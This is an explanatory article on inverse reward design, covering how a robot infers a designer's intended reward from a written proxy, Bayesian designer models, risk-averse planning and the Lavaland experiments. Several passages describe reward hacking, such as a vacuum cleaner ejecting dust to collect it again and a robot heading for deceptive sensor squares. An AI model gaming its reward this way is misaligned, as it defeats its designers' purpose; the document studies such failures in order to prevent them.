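# Inverse reward design: treating a designer's written reward as evidence of what was intended

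## Why not take the written reward at face value?

Inverse reward design is a family of artificial intelligence methods that use the reward function a designer wrote for a robot or software agent to infer what the designer wanted. A reward function is a rule that scores what happens, and an agent ordinarily tries to get the highest score it can. Under inverse reward design, the agent instead treats the written rule as evidence about a second rule, which expresses what the designer wants in every environment. It interprets that evidence in light of the environments the designer had in mind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan began this line of work at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017.

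*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces the problem with a story about an engineer, Alice, and her robot, Rob, which has to drive to a target. Alice expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognize those terrains and writes a reward that favors reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Rob then comes upon lava. The perception system was not trained on lava, so its output there is meaningless, and so is the reward Rob computes from it. If that reward happens to be high, Rob drives into the lava.

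The rule Alice wrote is the proxy reward. The rule she had in mind, which would penalize lava, is the true reward. The two lead to the same behavior in her training environments, lawns and dirt paths, but to different behavior in the test environment, which contains lava. A robot that maximizes the proxy reward as written is a literal agent.

### Markov decision processes and linear rewards

The formal setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. In the 2017 paper it has five parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that gives each state a number, and a horizon, which is the number of steps the agent has. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy tells the agent what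 to do in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states the agent actually passes through. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The process without its reward function is called a world model. An example is a map of lawns and paths with rules for moving around it, but nothing that ranks one route above another.

Much of the work on inverse reward design assumes that the reward is linear in features. A feature is a measured property of a state or route, such as the number of grass cells on it, and each feature has a weight that sets how much it counts. In symbols, the reward of a trajectory ξ is

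r(ξ; w) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

where the φs are the feature totals along the route and the ws are the weights. Suppose Alice awards 20 points for reaching the target and takes off 1 point for each cell of dirt and 3 for each cell of grass. A six-cell short cut across the lawn earns 20 − 18 = 2. A ten-cell detour on dirt earns 10, so Rob takes the detour. Now put a five-cell strip of lava between Rob and the target, with a weight of 0 because Alice never thought about it. Crossing the lava earns the full 20 points. If the true weight on lava is −100 per cell, the crossing is really worth −480.

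Alice could not have caught this by testing on lawns. A lawn has no lava cells, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero, and each route gets the same score whether that weight is 0, −100 or +100. Rob would have driven the same way in all three cases.

Linearity also makes policies easier to compare, because a policy's expected reward depends only on its average feature totals, or feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore equally good, whatever the weights are.

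### Side effects and reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes two broad ways for a reward function to go wrong. In a negative side effect, the reward covers only one task, so the agent has no incentive to avoid changing other parts of the environment, even where changes may be harmful. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in the way. Rob's lava is a failure of this kind. In reward hacking, the agent has an easy way to earn the reward as written while defeating its purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust does best by ejecting the dust and collecting it again.

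Adding a penalty for the vase would leave out the many similar things in a room, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can find and penalize every possible disruption. They suggest, among other remedies, making the agent uncertain about its reward and having it start from the assumption that a random change to the world is more likely to be bad than good, though they note the difficulty of defining a baseline from which to measure change. Inverse reward design instead bases the uncertainty on the training environment. Alice tested on grass but not on lava, so Rob should be fairly sure about grass and unsure about lava. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, lists the method among the remedies for side effects and calls its results on toy problems promising.

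The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a bad reward more exactly. A reward is misspecified whenever the proxy does not preserve the true reward's ranking of outcomes. By this definition, Alice's reward is sound when comparing only routes over grass and dirt, but misspecified once routes over lava are included. Whether a reward is misspecified therefore depends on the environments considered as well as on the formula.

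Real designers seem to work much as Alice does. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports correspondence with researchers who had published work on self-driving cars. In all 8 cases where they described their process, they had set up a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or attributes by trial and error until the learned policy satisfied them. Eight papers from one field is a small sample, and only informal conversations support the suspicion that the practice is widespread elsewhere. Still, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes trial and error as the common recourse. Because a reward designed this way reflects what produced good behavior where the designer tried it, there is good reason to trust it there but much less reason to trust it elsewhere.

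### The reward design problem

Designers can also have good reasons to write a reward that differs from what they want. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes between the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness function that someone uses to judge the result. It defines the optimal reward for a given agent as the one that yields the highest expected fitness over a distribution of environments.

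In one experiment, researchers placed a simple learning agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry and nothing for drinking. But it could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The one that produced the most fitness gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. Some of the others made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too seldom. Anyone who took the winning reward function at face value would wrongly conclude that water mattered for its own sake.

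*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) traces this kind of advantage to the agent's limits. The agent hunted for worms at the ends of three corridors and could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible. At intermediate planning depths, adding a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently helped it eat more worms, in some cases by as much as planning two more steps ahead would have. Once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, it could foresee eating a worm from any position, and the bonus no longer helped.

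In these experiments the agent is limited, and the designer searches for a reward that makes up for its weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the agent plans well and that the proxy differs from the true reward because the designer makes mistakes. They define the reward design problem with four parts: a true reward r\*, the world model M̃ that the designer is writing for, a set of proxy rewards to choose from, and an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory when the agent receives a particular proxy in that world. The designer has to pick a proxy r̃ that leads to behavior with a high score under r\*. In the inverse problem, the agent has the proxy, the world model and a set of candidate true rewards, and it has to infer r\*, or at least a probability for each candidate.

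Inverse reward design ties the proxy to a particular world model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical treatment of agents that optimize imperfect proxies, instead assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed. An agent built on that assumption could learn nothing from the fact that Alice worked on a lawn. Inverse reward design uses that fact to determine which parts of her reward to trust.

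### Bayes' rule and inverse reinforcement learning

Working back from a proxy to a true reward is a matter of probability, and the tool is Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last factor is the prior, the probability the agent gives a candidate before seeing the proxy. The factor before it is the designer model, the probability that a designer with that true reward would write this proxy in that training environment. The posterior is proportional to (∝) their product, so the agent multiplies the two factors for each candidate and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

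Suppose Rob initially puts the probability that Alice minds grass at 50 percent. Suppose also that a designer who minds grass would write a reward like hers 60 percent of the time, and one who doesn't would write it 5 percent of the time. After reading the reward, Rob's probability that she minds grass is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92 percent. Lava is different because Alice was choosing a reward for lawns, where the weight on lava changes nothing. She was just as likely to write this reward if she dreads lava as if she is indifferent to it. Rob's probability that she dreads lava therefore stays at its prior value, whether that was 50 percent or 90 percent, and the same is true of anything else absent from the training environment.

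The same reasoning underlies an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent watches someone act and infers the reward that person is pursuing. If Alice steers Rob by hand along the ten-cell detour, an observer can infer that she dislikes grass. Many different rewards usually fit the same behavior, so Bayesian versions assign a probability to each one, and they also allow for human error. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a version in which the probability of an action rises with the exponential of β times its long-run value. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action.

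In inverse reward design, the agent observes a written reward instead of a demonstration. A designer might prefer writing a reward to demonstrating. Hadfield-Menell points out that nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by controlling its motors directly. But a person can specify a reward for a complicated movement without performing it, and the planning algorithm finds the motor commands.

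### Assistance games

Both methods fit inside a larger model, the assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits its introduction to research on "hidden-goal" decision processes by Alan Fern and colleagues and to research on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff at every step. The payoff depends on a parameter θ that only the human can see. The robot knows the possible values of θ and their prior probabilities, and it learns more by watching what the human does. It learns what the human wants without coming to want the same things for itself. For example, a robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to fetch coffee for that person.

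Since the robot is watching, the human's actions also give it information about θ. In an example from the 2016 paper, a human and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples, so two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each is worth 1.00. But if every θ between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, a robot that assumes the human is simply maximizing the value of their own two items will see two staples, conclude that θ is below one half, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human then loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

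Writing a reward function is another such action. Hadfield-Menell treats reward design as a class of assistance games in which the designer makes a single move, writing down a proxy reward. The robot reads the proxy and then acts, but the true reward determines the payoff for both, so the proxy serves as a message about that payoff. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game with the same structure. In each round, the human turns a private preference into an action, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

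What a message conveys depends on how the sender chooses messages. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes this point about assistance games in general, where the robot's change of belief depends on both the action it sees and the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done with other goals. The 2017 method fills in that policy by assuming that Alice means well and writes her weights for a robot that will follow them literally on the lawn. Unlike the human with the paperclips, she does not choose her weights to teach a reader who will interpret them.

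Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand one another in conversation. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The inference depends on what the speaker could have said and had reason to say. Alice had no reason to mention lava when writing for a lawn, so Rob should not read the missing penalty as permission. If she had tested Rob on ground where the quickest route crossed lava and still left the weight at zero, the omission would have been good evidence that she did not mind.

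## How does a robot infer the intended reward from the written one?

To carry out this inference, Rob needs to know how likely Alice was to write her reward under each possible true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive this probability from a single premise, Assumption 1, which is that a proxy reward is likely to the extent that it leads to behavior with high true reward in the training environment. The proxy doesn't have to resemble the true reward. If Rob would drive the same way whether Alice wrote −3 or −30 for grass, the two proxies are equally likely under this assumption.

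Rob needs the agent model and the set of proxies Alice could have written, in addition to her actual proxy, the training world model and the candidate true rewards. With these, Rob can work out what would have happened if she had written a different proxy. The candidate true rewards can differ in form from the proxies. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) assumes that proxies are linear in features but lets the true reward take any form, as long as the robot has a prior over it and can approximate a posterior.

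### The designer model

Write w\* for the true weights, w̃ for the proxy weights and M̃ for the training environment. Let φ̃ stand for the feature expectations of a robot that follows w̃ in M̃. The expected true reward of that behavior is w\*·φ̃, the sum of each true weight times its average feature total. The designer model is then

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

where β, the rationality parameter, plays the same role as in inverse reinforcement learning. If one proxy would earn 2 points more of true reward than another, a designer with β = 1 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to write the better one. At β = 2 the ratio is about 55. Since the ratio depends on the size of the gap, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Doubling every true weight has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the units of the reward.

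The formula also requires an agent model, because φ̃ depends on how the robot behaves when it follows a proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the maximum-entropy distribution, in which the probability of a trajectory ξ is proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)). Such a robot usually takes a good route but sometimes a worse one. The method doesn't need this particular distribution, at least in principle. Hadfield-Menell later noted that any rule that turns a proxy into behavior would work. The example below uses a simpler rule, under which the robot always takes the route that scores highest.

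### A worked example

Suppose Alice's training map has two routes to the target. Route A takes four steps on dirt, and route B takes two steps on grass. Written as counts of steps on dirt, grass and lava, A is (4, 0, 0) and B is (0, 2, 0). Alice can write one of two proxy rewards. With weights (−1, −3, 0), A scores −4 and B scores −6, so Rob takes A. With weights (−1, −1, 0), A scores −4 and B scores −2, so Rob takes B.

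Rob initially gives equal probability to three candidates for the true weights: w₁ = (−1, −3, 0), w₂ = (−1, −3, −10) and w₃ = (−1, −1, 0). Let β be 1, and suppose Alice writes (−1, −3, 0).

If w₁ is true, her proxy produces a route worth −4 and the other proxy would have produced one worth −6, so she writes her proxy with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.881. The probability is the same for w₂, because neither route touches lava. If w₃ is true, route B is better, and she writes a proxy leading to A with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or 0.119. The priors are equal, so Rob divides each probability by their sum, 1.881.

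| True weights (dirt, grass, lava) | True reward of A | True reward of B | Probability that Alice writes (−1, −3, 0) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = (−1, −3, 0) | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| w₂ = (−1, −3, −10) | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| w₃ = (−1, −1, 0) | −4 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.063 |

The probability that the true weight on grass is −3 has risen from 0.667 to 0.937, but w₁ and w₂, which differ only on lava, are still equally likely.

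The total probability that lava costs 10 points has nevertheless risen, from 0.333 to 0.468, because the grass and lava penalties are correlated across the three candidates. The only candidate with a mild grass penalty, w₃, also gives lava no extra penalty, and it has lost most of its probability. Adding a fourth candidate, (−1, −1, −10), removes the correlation. The posteriors become 0.440, 0.440, 0.060 and 0.060, and the probability that lava costs 10 points is one half both before and after Rob reads the proxy. A written reward can thus shift the robot's beliefs about something absent from the training environment, but only through a correlation already in the prior.

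The result also depends on how reliably Alice expects Rob to follow a proxy. Under the maximum-entropy agent model, Rob would take the higher-scoring route only 88 percent of the time. The two proxies would then lead to more similar behavior, so Alice would have less reason to prefer one over the other, and the posteriors would be 0.451, 0.451 and 0.098.

The same arithmetic leaves Rob unsure about features that always occur together. Suppose the third number counted readings from a second grass sensor instead of steps on lava, so that B = (0, 2, 2). The weights (−1, −3, 0), (−1, 0, −3) and (−1, −1.5, −1.5) all give B a score of −6, and no proxy written for this map would let Rob tell them apart. If the two sensors later disagree, Rob has no reason to trust the one Alice used over the other.

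### The sum over proxies

The designer model as stated gives only relative probabilities. To get actual ones, Rob has to divide by a normalizing constant, the sum of the same expression over every proxy that Alice could have written. For a candidate w, the posterior is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w), where Z̃(w) = Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

and φᵢ stands for the feature expectations of the i-th possible proxy. When the weights can vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral.

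In this example, everything Rob learns comes from differences in Z̃. Alice's proxy leads to route A, and all three candidates put a weight of −1 on dirt, so the numerator is e⁻⁴ for each. Without Z̃, each posterior would stay at one third. But Z̃ is about 0.021 for w₁ and w₂ and about 0.154 for w₃. It is larger for w₃ because a designer with those weights had a better proxy available. If w₃ is what Alice intended, she did not choose that better proxy.

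For every term in the sum, Rob has to solve a planning problem to find out what a robot would do under that proxy. This is easy with two proxies, but twenty features with ten possible weights each allow 10²⁰. Mindermann and colleagues used test problems with twenty features and normally considered a million candidate true rewards. In the one experiment where every candidate was also a possible proxy, they had to cut the set to 10,000 to make the exact calculation feasible.

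The posterior has its own normalizing constant, a sum over candidate true rewards, which came to 1.881 in the example. Another reviewer of the 2017 paper confused it with Z̃ until the authors clarified the passage. Mindermann and colleagues point out that this sum needs no additional planning. Once the robot has stored the trajectories that each proxy leads to, it can score them under any candidate reward by multiplying and adding.

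Rob can often avoid the sum over true rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which adopts the same designer model, uses the Metropolis algorithm to draw samples from the posterior. The algorithm proposes random moves between candidates. It always accepts a move to a more probable candidate, and accepts a move to a less probable one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two posteriors. For example, it would accept a proposed move from w₁ to w₃ 13.5 percent of the time. The 1.881 cancels out of that ratio, but Z̃ remains because it differs from candidate to candidate. Statisticians call a problem with this structure "doubly intractable."

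### Sampling the proxies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose two ways to approximate Z̃. One is to draw N proxies at random and add up only their terms, together with an extra term for the candidate itself:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

Here φ_w stands for the feature expectations of a robot that optimizes w in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included the extra term because it helped in practice. Hadfield-Menell says it probably helped because the largest term in a sum of exponentials tends to dominate the sum, and by definition no behavior scores higher under w than the one that optimizes w.

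Suppose Rob samples a single proxy on Alice's map, and it leads to route A. Without the extra term, Ẑ is e⁻⁴ for every candidate, so Rob learns nothing. With the term, the constant for w₃ includes the e⁻² that a designer with those weights could have got from route B. The posteriors are then 0.447, 0.447 and 0.107, fairly close to the exact values even though the sample missed the only proxy that leads to B.

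Some copies of the 2017 paper misprint the extra term as w·φ_w, without the exponential. For w₁ that term would equal −4, which would make the whole constant, and therefore the probability, negative. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation includes the exponential.

Rob plans once for each sampled proxy and reuses the results, but must solve another planning problem to find φ_w for each new candidate w. Hadfield-Menell considers this feasible in environments where inverse reinforcement learning already runs efficiently.

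### Treating the proxy as demonstrations

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

Z(w) = ( Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)) )^β

This constant comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. The method assigns a person's trajectory ξ the probability exp(w·φ(ξ)), divided by the sum of the same expression over all trajectories. For n independent demonstrations with average feature totals φ̄, these probabilities multiply to exp(n w·φ̄) divided by the nth power of that sum. Replacing n with β and φ̄ with φ̃ gives the approximate posterior for inverse reward design, apart from the prior.

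Rob plans a route on the training map using Alice's proxy, records the average feature totals, and treats that behavior as if a person had demonstrated it β times. With β = 10, the proxy counts as much as ten demonstrations. The better Rob thinks Alice is at designing rewards, the more demonstrations the proxy is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't find this reduction to learning from demonstrations surprising, because they think a proxy only conveys which behavior is good in the training environment.

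The number of trajectories can also be very large. A robot with four possible moves at each step has about a million ten-step action sequences. But a recursion that works backward from the last step, state by state, can compute the sum without listing them or planning separately for every possible proxy.

The approximation is exact on Alice's map because each of the two routes has one proxy, so the sum over trajectories equals the sum over proxies. The two sums differ once several proxies lead to the same route. Suppose Alice could also have written (−1, −5, 0), which also sends Rob along A. The exact posterior for w₃ rises from 0.063 to 0.102, because a designer with those weights now has two ways to end up with the wrong route and only one way to get the right one. The approximate posterior stays at 0.063 because the approximation ignores how many proxies lead to each behavior. This may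 matter little in practice, since a real robot will seldom know which reward functions its designer could have come up with, and the exact calculation depends on that list being right.

Whatever a robot does to maximize a linear proxy is the best behavior under at least one set of weights, the proxy's own. This gives the proxy an advantage over a real demonstration or a direct order, because someone who controls a robot directly can easily make the mistake of ordering an action that no weights favor over all the others. Hadfield-Menell gives an example with three actions, whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others, so if a person orders it, a robot that infers weights from the order and then maximizes the resulting reward will have no reason to comply.

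### Shifting the features

Both constants keep the robot from favoring a candidate merely because it scores every trajectory highly. Formally, adding the same vector φ₀ to the features of the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged (Proposition 1 of the 2017 paper). The shift doesn't alter which trajectories a robot prefers, so each proxy still leads to the same behavior. It multiplies the numerator exp(β w·φ̃) and each term in the constant by exp(β w·φ₀), so this factor cancels. The same argument works for the constant borrowed from inverse reinforcement learning.

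Suppose one step of lava lies directly in front of the target, where Rob can't avoid it. The routes become A = (4, 0, 1) and B = (0, 2, 1). Under w₂ they are now worth −14 and −16 instead of −4 and −6. Without a normalizing constant, Rob would take these lower values as strong evidence against w₂. With one, the posteriors are again 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. So even if the training environment contains lava, Alice's choice of proxy is evidence about the intended reward for lava only if the amount of lava depends on the route.

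The proof adds φ₀ to the features of each state. With a fixed horizon, every trajectory has the same number of steps, so all the totals shift equally. Because routes A and B differ in length, this example has to apply the shift directly to the totals.

Because of the invariance, the posterior gives no common zero point for scores under different candidate rewards. If the robot compares those scores, as in risk-averse planning, its planner has to supply one.

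### Why these words and not others?

The inference from "some of the apples" to "not all of them" belongs to pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people convey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow an approach to pragmatics that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. Recent models of the inference use two levels of Bayesian reasoning.

A literal listener considers only whether a sentence is true. "Some of the apples are red" is true even if all of them are red, so a literal listener who began with even odds between "all" and "some but not all" still has even odds after hearing it. "All of the apples are red" would leave only one possibility. A speaker then picks among true sentences, each in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would give to the facts after hearing it. If all the apples are red, this speaker says "all" two thirds of the time and "some" one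 third. If only some are red, the speaker always says "some." A second listener, who also began with even odds but reasons about how the speaker chooses, hears "some" and assigns a 75 percent probability to not all the apples being red.

In inverse reward design, the literal listener is the robot that Alice has in mind, which follows her proxy literally on the training map. Alice is the speaker. Rob is the second listener, who works backward from her choice, and the constant Z̃ accounts for the sentences she could have used instead. The analogy isn't perfect, because an ordinary speaker wants the listener to believe something true, while Alice only wants the robot to drive well.

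As in conversation, what a message conveys depends on the setting. On Alice's original map, writing (−1, −3, 0) nearly settled the value of grass but left the value of lava open. Suppose the map also has a third route, C, with one step of dirt and one of lava, and Alice chooses among three proxies: (−1, −3, 0), (−1, −1, 0) and (−1, −3, −10). The first two send Rob along C, and the third sends him along A. Alice again writes (−1, −3, 0). If lava were really worth −10 points, she would have given up 7 points of true reward by leaving out the penalty, so the probability of w₂ drops to about 0.001. The probabilities of w₁ and w₃ end up at almost exactly one half each. C is the best route under both, and Alice had no reason to care what she wrote for grass. Rob can therefore nearly rule out the lava penalty, but he can't tell which value she intended for grass.

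## How should the robot act while unsure, and what happened in tests?

A posterior describes what Rob believes, but he still needs a rule for choosing a route when the candidate rewards disagree about which route is best. The obvious rule is to maximize expected reward, which is the average of a route's scores under all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. When rewards are linear in features, the average simplifies:

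E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ)

The left side is the expected reward of route ξ, and the right side is its reward under the average weights. A robot that maximizes expected reward therefore behaves exactly as if it were certain that the average weights were correct. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be 0 or −10, the robot plans as though it knew the weight was −5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues decided against this rule because it ignores the uncertainty found by the inference.

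After seeing Alice's proxy, (−1, −3, 0), Rob assigned a probability of 0.468 each to w₁ = (−1, −3, 0) and w₂ = (−1, −3, −10), and 0.063 to w₃ = (−1, −1, 0). Suppose he arrives at a test map with two new routes. Route C takes two steps on dirt and one on lava, written (2, 0, 1). Route D takes eight steps on dirt, written (8, 0, 0).

| How Rob scores a route | C | D | Route he takes |
|---|---|---|---|
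| Proxy reward as written | −2 | −8 | C, across the lava |
| Average over the posterior | −6.68 | −8 | C, across the lava |
| Worst candidate | −12 | −8 | D, around the lava |

The average weight on lava is −4.68, but going around the lava loses six extra points in dirt, so Rob crosses it. The result depends on how negative the candidates' weights on lava are. If w₂ had a weight of −13 on lava, the average for C would be −8.09, and Rob would take the detour.

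If the prior is symmetric around zero, lava is as likely to be good as bad, so its average weight stays at zero and Rob crosses it, as the literal agent does. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell said that, for all the robot knows, the strange terrain might be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold. He called the bell-shaped prior in the 2017 work lazy and said that a better one would give more weight to catastrophic failures. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that fatter tails alone wouldn't help if they were equally fat on both sides. Risk-averse planning has a similar effect to a prior skewed toward bad outcomes, but doesn't require anyone to specify how likely each kind of catastrophe is.

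### Planning for the worst case

In the 2017 method, the robot draws a set of candidate weights from the posterior and looks for the route whose lowest score across the set is as high as possible:

ξ\* = argmax_ξ min_w w·φ(ξ)

Route C is worth −12 under w₂, and route D is worth −8 under every candidate, so Rob takes D. That choice is 6 points worse than C if lava turns out to be harmless, and 4 points better if w₂ is right.

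"Worst" here means the worst candidate in the sample, so the number of draws affects how cautious the robot is. Three draws from Rob's posterior would miss w₂ about 15 percent of the time, and ten would miss it less than 0.2 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell relates the rule to value at risk, a measure from finance that marks a low percentile of possible outcomes. The lowest of 19 random draws, for example, falls on average at the 5th percentile.

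The rule also has a more cautious version, in which the robot looks for the worst candidate separately at each step:

ξ\* = argmax_ξ Σₜ min_w w·φ(sₜ)

where sₜ is the state at step t. Suppose a map has both lava and thin ice, and Rob has drawn two candidates. One puts −10 on lava and 0 on ice, and the other does the reverse. A short cut that crosses one square of each scores −10 under either candidate, so its worst score for the whole route is −10. Step by step, the worst scores are −10 for the lava and −10 for the ice, a total of −20. If the detour costs 15 points, Rob takes the short cut under the whole-route rule and the detour under the per-step rule.

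When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planning methods before their main experiment, the per-step rule was substantially more robust, though it can seem paranoid because neither candidate penalizes both terrains. They suspect this is because the robot has only a sample of the posterior. Suppose lava and ice each carry a true penalty of 10 points, and the posterior gives each of them, independently, a one-in-ten chance of being that bad. With 20 draws, the chance that at least one candidate penalizes lava and at least one penalizes ice is 77 percent, and that is enough for the per-step rule. The chance that at least one candidate penalizes both is only 18 percent. With more unfamiliar terrains, the chance that one candidate penalizes all of them is even smaller.

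The per-step rule is also easier to compute. Each state gets one number, its lowest score under any candidate, and an ordinary planner can use those numbers as a reward function. The whole-route rule can't be written as a separate reward for each state, so it needs another technique, such as linear programming.

### Choosing a reference point

The worst-case rule has a flaw that averaging doesn't share. Suppose an engineer subtracts route C's feature totals from those of both routes. C becomes (0, 0, 0), and D becomes (6, 0, −1). The difference in score between the routes stays the same under every candidate. But C now scores 0 under all three, while D scores −6 under w₁ and w₃ and +4 under w₂. D's worst score is −6, so Rob takes C and drives across the lava.

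If the engineer subtracts the totals for D instead, D scores 0 and C has a worst score of −4, so Rob takes the detour. Rob picks whichever route has its features set to zero, unless the other route is better under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly undesirable, because the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. Under the averaging rule, C beats D by 1.32 points in every version.

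The same problem can arise even if nobody changes the features. Because adding a constant to every route's score leaves the posterior unchanged, these constants drift at random while the sampling algorithm runs. Suppose this drift adds 20 points to every route's score under w₂. C is then worth 8 and D is worth 12, so w₂ no longer gives the lowest score for either route. The lowest scores are now −2 for C and −8 for D, so Rob chooses C and crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" for this reason, and that it took him a long time to find out why.

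The remedy is to give each candidate a reference score cᵢ and subtract it before comparing candidates:

ξ\* = argmax_ξ minᵢ (wᵢ·φ(ξ) − cᵢ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The initial state.** The robot's starting state has a value of zero under every candidate. A robot that is very unsure about everything else will tend to stay where it is.
- **The training feature counts.** The reference is wᵢ·φ̃, the score that candidate i gives to the behavior the proxy produced in the training environment. An unsure robot tries to match the features of that behavior.
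- **The other trajectories.** The reference is the logarithm of the normalizing constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, log Σ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)). After the subtraction, a route's score is the log probability that a maximum-entropy robot with weights wᵢ would take it. The robot looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

The choice of reference can decide whether Rob drives into the lava. On the training map, Alice's proxy led to route A, which is worth −4 under all three candidates. With A as the reference, the worst score is −8 for C, which crosses the lava, and −4 for D, the detour, so Rob takes the detour. An extra 20 points on w₂ would make no difference, because A would gain them too. With the other trajectories as the reference, and C and D as the only routes, the worst score is −4.02 for C and −6.00 for D. Rob crosses the lava,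 because the detour would lose 6 points if lava is harmless, while crossing would lose only about 4 if it isn't.

The training feature counts did best in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the training and test maps were so similar that the robot could usually find a route like the ones it had seen. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. On the podcast, Filan asked whether a robot that interprets its instructions would be less predictable than one that simply follows them. Hadfield-Menell said the designer can add some predictability through the reference point, which determines what the robot falls back on when it is unsure. The inference can't supply this fallback, so, as he put it, "you have to say what to do in that case."

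### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves north, south, east or west over dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The true reward favors getting to the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps had the same ratio of dirt to grass, but 5 percent of each map was lava. The map generator made neighboring squares more likely to have the same terrain.

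The experiment had four conditions. In two of them, the robot had features that directly indicated the terrain:

- **Side effects.** There was one indicator for each terrain, including lava, but no lava in the training environment.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors each had indicators for grass, dirt and target, and they always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A literal agent that relied on the wrong sensor would head for the lava if it was closer than the real target.

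In the other two conditions, the robot couldn't observe the terrain directly. Each square gave it 50 numbers, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose mean and spread depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give a target square 1 point, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and had forgotten about lava:

- **Raw observations.** The researchers sampled 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target squares and used linear regression to find weights on the 50 numbers that came close to the intended rewards.
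- **Classifier features.** A classifier labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigned the intended reward to each label. The classifier had no label for lava.

The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. They compared the literal agent with a robot that combined inverse reward design and risk-averse planning, and they tried both approximations of the normalizing constant.

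In the side-effects condition, the robot using inverse reward design avoided the lava that the literal agent tended to drive through. In the reward-hacking condition, it was less likely to go to the deceptive squares and headed for targets on which both sensors agreed. The results with raw observations were similar, even though no feature stood for lava. Grass, dirt and target squares differ from one another along only a few directions in a 50-dimensional space, and lava differs from them along others, so the training environment provides little evidence about the weights that matter most for lava. Some candidate reward functions in the posterior penalize lava, and a risk-averse robot tends to avoid it because of them.

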